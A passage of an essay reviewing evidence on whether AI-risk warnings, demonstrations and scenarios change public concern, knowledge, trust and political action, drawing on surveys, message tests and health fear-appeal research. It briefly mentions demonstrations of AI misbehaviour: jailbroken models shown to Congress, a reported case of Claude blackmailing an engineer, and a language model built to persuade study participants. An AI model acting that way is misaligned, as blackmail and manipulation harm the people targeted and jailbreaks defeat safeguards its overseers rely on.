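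The median rose from 50% to 70%, partly because of how the survey worked. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of those two ranges. If a few people near the middle of the audience move up one range, the median can jump by 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen if governments step in.

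Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 respondents who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This could be because the newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they were less able to spot weak ones.

The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. Before the talk, their mean estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the increase would look larger than it was. The two authors, one of whom gave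 the talk, acknowledge most of these problems.

Respondents also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs with greater clarity. That may be right, but a persuasive talk full of mistakes would also make its audience more confident.

Some advocates simply ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after an average of three minutes of material on catastrophic risks. At Harvard, only a third of respondents raised their estimates after an hour. The Harvard audience had less room to raise them, but the wording of the question probably explains a good part of the gap. People who have just read a warning can guess the hoped-for answer when asked whether it made them more concerned.

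### Knowledge

None of these studies measured whether people came away knowing more about AI. Hou and colleagues gave their readers a comprehension test, but used it to exclude anyone who scored below seven out of nine. Because the article could be wrong, passing the test shows only that someone had read it.

Researchers can measure knowledge most easily when they know the right answer. In the experiment with the fake Obama video, they knew that he had never said those words, so they could count how many people it deceived. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so researchers cannot judge whether a change from 50% to 57% is right or wrong.

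Most demonstrations involve facts that a researcher could ask about. After the House briefing on jailbroken models, for example, a researcher could have asked members whether ChatGPT would have responded the same way. A researcher could also ask newspaper readers whether the engineer whom Claude blackmailed was a real person. These questions would take a minute and be far more informative than asking whether people found the experience scary.

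*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules. But this did not translate directly into support for regulation, which depended more on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on 14,239 survey observations, links both perceived risk and knowledge of AI to people's preferences about regulation. Because surveys like these only show which opinions go together, they can't show that teaching people about AI would change their political views.

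### Trust

Voters who heard a general warning about deepfakes also became more suspicious of genuine videos, so studies of warnings should measure trust separately from the harm the warnings are meant to prevent.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments that tested whether a short warning makes people harder for AI to persuade. Participants first stated their opinion on a topic and how much they trusted AI in general. The researchers then randomly chose who would see the warning. Everyone had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a language model that was trying to change their mind, then answered the same questions again. In one of the studies, a third group also learned what the model was trying to do. According to the paper's title, the warning gave people some protection.

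Of the experiments on AI, this one comes closest to a demonstration with a proper control group. Participants interacted with a real persuasive model rather than a description of one, and comparing those who were warned with those who were not showed the effect of the warning. The researchers also asked about trust in AI before and after, so they could check whether warned participants had resisted only that model or had come to distrust AI in general.

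*Are You Sure?* (2026) also used working systems. Participants carried out tasks with AI agents, then said whether their trust in AI had gone up or down and whether they would be more cautious in future. Those who said they would be more cautious may have become equally cautious about everything an agent does, without learning to recognise its mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving people a mixture of good and bad results from an agent and seeing which ones they accept.

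Audiences also have to trust the person giving the warning. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran a dial test, in which people register their reactions moment by moment as they listen to a message. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that in the first round the firm told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the Hugging Face attack became known, and the firm changed its script. This was sensible, because a break-in reported by its victim is harder to dismiss than warnings from AI executives who listeners think are trying to sell something.

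### Dates and personal stories

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or the Citrini memo and compared them with people who hadn't read it. Two experiments did test features of such scenarios, namely a near date and a concrete story.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment that Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, ran at the university in March 2024. They tested whether people worry more when AI is predicted to threaten jobs sooner. Three groups read that experts expected this by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a fourth group read no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Reading about AI's rapid progress did lead people to expect automation somewhat sooner, and the researchers found a modest rise in concern about unemployment when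 they combined the three groups given dates. But people's policy preferences hardly changed.

The Menon and Zhang result suggests that the early date in the title of *AI 2027* may have done little by itself to frighten readers. This is weak evidence, though, because a few sentences about expert predictions are much less gripping than a long story about spies and runaway software.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), by University of Michigan researchers, describes a test of an AI system that helps people write an account of their own lives in a possible future. Some participants wrote a personal story with the system, some read an ordinary vignette about the same future, and some wrote about something unrelated. The study covered science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not AI risk. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers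 normally vary.

| Outcome | Against the vignette | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, in the two subjects | 0.36 and 0.38 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy attitudes, satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An ordinary vignette is the closest thing here to a published scenario, and subtracting the first column from the second gives a rough estimate of its effect. The vignette seems to have made the risk feel closer by about half a standard deviation. But it changed attitudes on satellite security by only about 0.13 standard deviations, and its effect on attitudes to science funding was zero or slightly negative. A scenario can therefore make a danger feel real to readers while barely changing what they want done about it.

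The personal stories were more persuasive, but mainly about satellite security, possibly because few people had an opinion on it before the experiment, whereas many already had one about public spending on science. If so, vivid stories about AI would have changed more minds in 2017 than they will now.

### Which message would make people act?

The best-known test of AI messages came from people who wanted to use the most effective one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners need to mobilise the public to get AI regulated, and that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people. They worked for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public in AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to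 want that message to do badly. But they had already built a case against it from psychology and polling, and they present the test as validation of that case.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each respondent saw four messages at random, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Jobs ranked first and children second. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

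This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important, but for the same reason it can't show whether any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all six are highly persuasive. Someone who would act on every theme could give the same answers as someone who would act on none. Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not give people a petition and count signatures.

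Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, respondents picked the theme's messages as the best about as often as the worst. Better writing might have raised the extinction theme's score too, although probably not enough to beat the jobs theme.

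In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss, the subject that people found most compelling, may therefore lead them to retrain rather than act politically.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured actual behaviour by looking at internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides among young people who had been confiding in chatbots. A search is a very small action, and the timing could have had other causes, but people made these searches without a researcher asking them to.

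Advocates may not need to frighten anyone to get support for their policies. In the first round of the Engagious test, respondents backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That fits with Menon and Zhang's finding that policy preferences did not change when worry rose a little. Neither result shows whether worry makes people who already support a policy more likely to act on that support.

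### What health campaigns can teach

Health researchers have tested frightening messages for much longer. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). Each experiment compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

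The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the frightened group has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than one from the other group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

| Kind of message | Effect | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 58% |
| Tells people they can do something effective | 0.43 | 62% |
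| Doesn't tell them | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommends doing it repeatedly | 0.21 | 56% |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 57% |

Witte's model predicts that people who are frightened and see no way out will reject the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a weaker effect. Messages that didn't tell people they could act, or that acting would help, were about half as effective, but they still worked on average, and no kind of message made things worse. The most frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

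Average effects can hide large differences between messages. In one of the larger experiments in the collection, Wong and Cappella (2009) showed smokers frightening messages with strong or weak statements about their ability to quit. The version with strong statements raised intentions to quit by 0.81, and the other had no effect. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute over fear appeals in general, in which opponents argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

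One reason Trippenbach and colleagues give for the failure of extinction messages is that people defend themselves against reminders of death, an idea from terror management theory. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. It tested several of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found support for none of them.

These results should carry over well to some AI harms. A phishing email or a cloned voice threatens a particular person, who can do something about it right away, such as agreeing on a family password. This is similar to getting vaccinated, the kind of single, effective action that frightening messages are best at encouraging.

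The comparison is much weaker for an AI catastrophe. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and the 95% confidence interval for their average effect runs from 0.02 to 0.45, so the effect could be close to zero. Individuals also have no way to protect themselves that is comparable to sunscreen. At most, a campaigner can truthfully say that large numbers of letters to Congress have sometimes changed laws, and nobody has tested how well that works as an efficacy statement about AI.

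Even health research has less evidence on people's actions than on their opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a plain one. In the larger meta-analysis, messages that stressed only how serious a danger was had no clear effect on behaviour, but messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did. Warnings about AI catastrophe tend to stress how serious it would be while staying vague about when or how it would reach the person watching.

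The gap between fear and action is unsurprising. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argued that knowing someone is afraid isn't enough to predict whether they will sell shares, check the forecast or run away. Some readers of the Citrini memo did sell, but acting on their fear was unusually easy for them.

### Do the effects last?

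Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all asked their questions within the same session or evening, so their results don't show whether any change would fade within days or last for years.

The health experiments offer some evidence that effects last. Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped them by how long researchers waited to measure the outcome. For waits of more than two weeks, the average effect was 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that didn't, no smaller than on the first day. However, these are different experiments on different subjects, and only 27 samples had such a long wait. Researchers may also have followed up mainly where they expected a lasting effect. The results for waits of up to two weeks were erratic, averaging 0.79 for messages that mentioned death and 0.02 for the rest.

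Opinions about AI could also fade faster than opinions about smoking. A smoker's cough may remind him of the warning, but someone who heard Soares speak at Harvard probably used a chatbot the next morning and found it helpful.

### Why polls can't settle it

Americans have become warier of AI. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that respondents to its national survey leaned towards seeing AI as a risk rather than a benefit. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. These results don't show whether campaigners caused the change.

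But people also met chatbots at work and at school that year, read about layoffs and argued about data centres. According to Research!America, nearly a quarter of the advertisements at the 2026 Super Bowl promoted AI or were made with it. Some of the wariness also concerns subjects that the famous demonstrations did not cover. In a Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, reported by Trippenbach and colleagues, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In the same survey, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

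A poll would probably miss even a very effective demonstration. If one reached 5% of American adults and changed one in ten of them from unworried to worried, the share of adults who are worried would rise by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, a pollster would need to interview more than 150,000 people before the demonstration and as many again after it, and would still not know what had caused the rise.

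An experiment could answer the question with far fewer people. Researchers could pay a random half of a panel to watch a recorded demonstration, such as Anthropic showing Mythos to the House committee, and have the other half watch something else. A month later, they would ask all the participants what the model had done and under what conditions, how worried they were, and whom they trusted, and then offer them a real petition to sign.
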